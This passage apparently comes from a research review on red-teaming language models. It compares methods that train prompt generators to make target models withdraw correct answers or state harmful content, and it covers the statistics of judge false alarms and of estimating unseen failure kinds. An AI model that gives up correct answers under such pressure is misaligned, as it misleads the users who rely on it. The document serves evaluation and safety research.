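| Method | Queries to the target before testing | Success at making it withdraw a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
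| Instructions only | 0 | 1.9% |
| Online, one message | up to 7,008 | 41.8% |
| Offline | 140,000 | 10.4% |

The offline method's one advantage is that a tester can reuse its training for other behaviours. Spread over 100 behaviours, the 140,000 conversations come to 1,400 each. The researchers suggest that the method could become competitive at about that scale, though it would still need a better success rate than it had here.

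The online method's success also depended on how it used its queries. With Mistral 7B as the target, training on one conversation instead of all 73, for the same number of steps, gave an average success rate of about 30%. Having the generator write down a strategy before each message raised the success rate from about 40% to almost 80%. Adding example strategies to the generator's instructions did not help.

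The main online results come from the same conversations that the generators trained on. This is acceptable in a search that aims to break one particular target, but it makes the rates a poor guide to success on new conversations. The 30% result is better evidence that the patterns also work on new ones. For withdrawn answers, training also rewarded the generator based on the probability of the words "I made a mistake", so a tester who receives only text could not copy the method exactly.

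The comparison also depends on the definition of a hit. If a hit is any reply containing the exact harmful statement, the one-message online method's average rises from 76.8% to 93.9%, while the offline method's falls from 14.5% to 3.7%. This definition counts some replies that quote the statement only to condemn it. The online method's success rate is about five times the offline method's under the original definition and about 25 times under this one.

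### When most of the flags are wrong

An imperfect judge can measure success rates of this size reasonably well, but it can greatly overestimate the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose a goblin appears in one transcript in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99.9% of harmless transcripts (its specificity). Among 100,000 transcripts, about ten contain a goblin, and the judge flags nine of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless transcripts, so only 8% of its flags are correct and the reported rate is 11 times the true rate.

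A judge that does well in an ordinary check can still be wrong in most of its flags when real failures are rare. On 201 hand-labelled examples of the preference task, 94% of the flags from Huang and colleagues' judge were right, and it caught 83% of the real failures. If a fifth of the examples were real failures, the judge wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the others. With the same error rates and one real failure in 10,000 examples, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

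There is a standard correction. The reported rate is a mixture of true and false flags:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the goblin example this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899, or 1 in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for judge models, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled transcripts.

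The correction works well for common behaviour but is unreliable here. If the specificity were 99.89% and the tester assumed 99.9%, the estimate would double. If it were 99.91%, the estimate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the reported rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half the true goblin rate would take about 400,000 labelled harmless transcripts, four times as many as the test contains.

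Even if both figures were known exactly, the problem would remain, because a count of 109 flags has a standard error of about ten, which is as large as the number of goblins. Calibrating the judge on one model and reusing the result on another adds a further risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge makes the same errors on both. That assumption could easily fail if one of the models often mentions garden gnomes.

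Having people read the flagged transcripts is much better than using the formula. There are only 109, and careful readers would discard the false alarms and keep the nine goblins. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of ten, with a relative standard error of about a third, compared with more than 100% for the formula. The tester also gets nine checked examples.

Reading the flagged transcripts doesn't reveal the cases the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that handle transactions and found that they recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and the study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. The rule of three also needs adjusting for missed cases. With no flags in 1,000 transcripts, the upper limit is 0.3% for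 a perfect judge but 1.5% for one that catches a fifth of cases. Transcripts from a model with a planted behaviour can help measure a judge's sensitivity, though the planted behaviour may be easier to spot than a natural one.

### How many kinds of failure are still missing

A tester who has confirmed nine failures may still have found only one kind of failure. The studies measure variety in several ways, and each can mislead. Self-BLEU compares wording, so it treats two phrasings of one idea as different. Similarity scores from an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, avoid that problem but can reflect irrelevant differences, such as those between scenarios. Skapars and Manino found that tilted and plain replies were about equally varied across scenarios, with average similarity scores within 0.02 of each other, but both sets came from the same 100 scenarios,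 which would account for much of the variety in each. Recipes and grids record which situations the prompts covered, but prompts that fill every cell of a grid can still all produce the same failure.

*PROBELLM* instead measures how varied the failures are. A model describes what went wrong in each failure, and the software groups failures by the question and this description together. For Llama 3.1 8B, it sorted 239 failures into 19 groups. The 241 grouped failures from existing benchmarks fell into only four, so the difference wasn't simply due to finding more failures. The method leaves out failures that fit no group, which were 37% of those it found for Llama. The study treats a lower share as better, but in a search for rare behaviour, some of those outliers may be the most interesting results.

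The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, also uses one-off results. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the fraction of a sample that appears exactly once. Suppose the tester sorts the 40 goblin replies from the earlier example by kind, such as goblins in machines and goblins in kitchens, and six replies are the only one of their kind. About 6/40, or 15%, of further hits should then be of new kinds. This is because the next hit can be treated like a reply picked at random from the 40, whose kind is missing from the other 39 only if it is one of the six.

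The estimate assumes independent hits, and repeating a prompt violates this assumption. Suppose that two of the five prompts with five goblins each produced a kind that no other prompt did. Each kind appears in more than one reply but under only one prompt, so counting by prompt makes both kinds one-offs and changes the estimate to 8/20, or 40%. This is the relevant figure for a tester who plans to write new prompts.

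The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the failures into kinds. It is 100% if every reply counts as its own kind and zero if every goblin counts as the same kind. Forcing the failures into a preset number of groups can hide kinds that appeared only once. The estimate doesn't give the number of kinds still missing, since the 15% could be made up of one common kind or hundreds of rare ones.

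Other fields already use this reasoning. The blog post *good turing fuzzing* applies it to fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to find faults. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes related rules for deciding when to stop sampling species, looking for bugs or repeating a question to a language model. The closest application to AI testing seems to be *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which estimates how often a deployed machine learning system will meet conditions that its data barely covers. No published study appears to have used the estimate for the kinds of behaviour that generated test prompts bring out. Trying it would take little work, because the tester needs only a sorted list of hits.

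Even a good estimate would cover only further output from the same generator. Huang and colleagues' one-message generator for Qwen3-8B used its "Wait a minute" pattern every time, so its hits would all be of one kind and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. Yet the researchers got other patterns by training generators on single conversations. An adaptive search has a similar problem because its source of prompts changes during the search.

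### Realistic prompts or more hits

Prompts that resemble real use give rates that are informative about behaviour outside the test. OpenAI's simulation predicted the direction of large changes in rates far better than its difficult prompts did. It also used one sample of conversations for all 20 behaviours, whereas a targeted test needs a new set of prompts for each. Realistic prompts also reveal the faults that users are likely to encounter. To find such faults, Rahn and colleagues search for categories of query instead of single prompts.

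A high hit rate helps testers find behaviour too rare to turn up in realistic samples, such as the one-in-ten-million failure mentioned in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If targeted prompts elicit the failure 1% of the time, a tester can expect an example within about 100 attempts, which is useful even if nobody knows how often users would see the failure.

A high hit rate also makes the judge's flags more trustworthy. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before and a true hit rate of 20%, 1,000 transcripts would give 180 correct flags and about one false alarm. The advantage is smaller if the prompts also produce many near misses, such as a gnome or a troll, that the judge mistakes for hits.

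A tester can get some of both by replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards, as OpenAI's researchers suggest. Suppose the goblin rate is 1 in 10,000 overall, and a filter that needs little compute picks out 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the goblins. Replaying 100,000 conversations at random would yield about ten goblins. Taking half of them from the risky group would yield about 450. The tester can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its real share of traffic.

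The tester gets 45 times as many examples, but the relative standard error of the rate falls only from about 32% to 15%. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from ordinary conversations, where a typical sample would contain at most one goblin.
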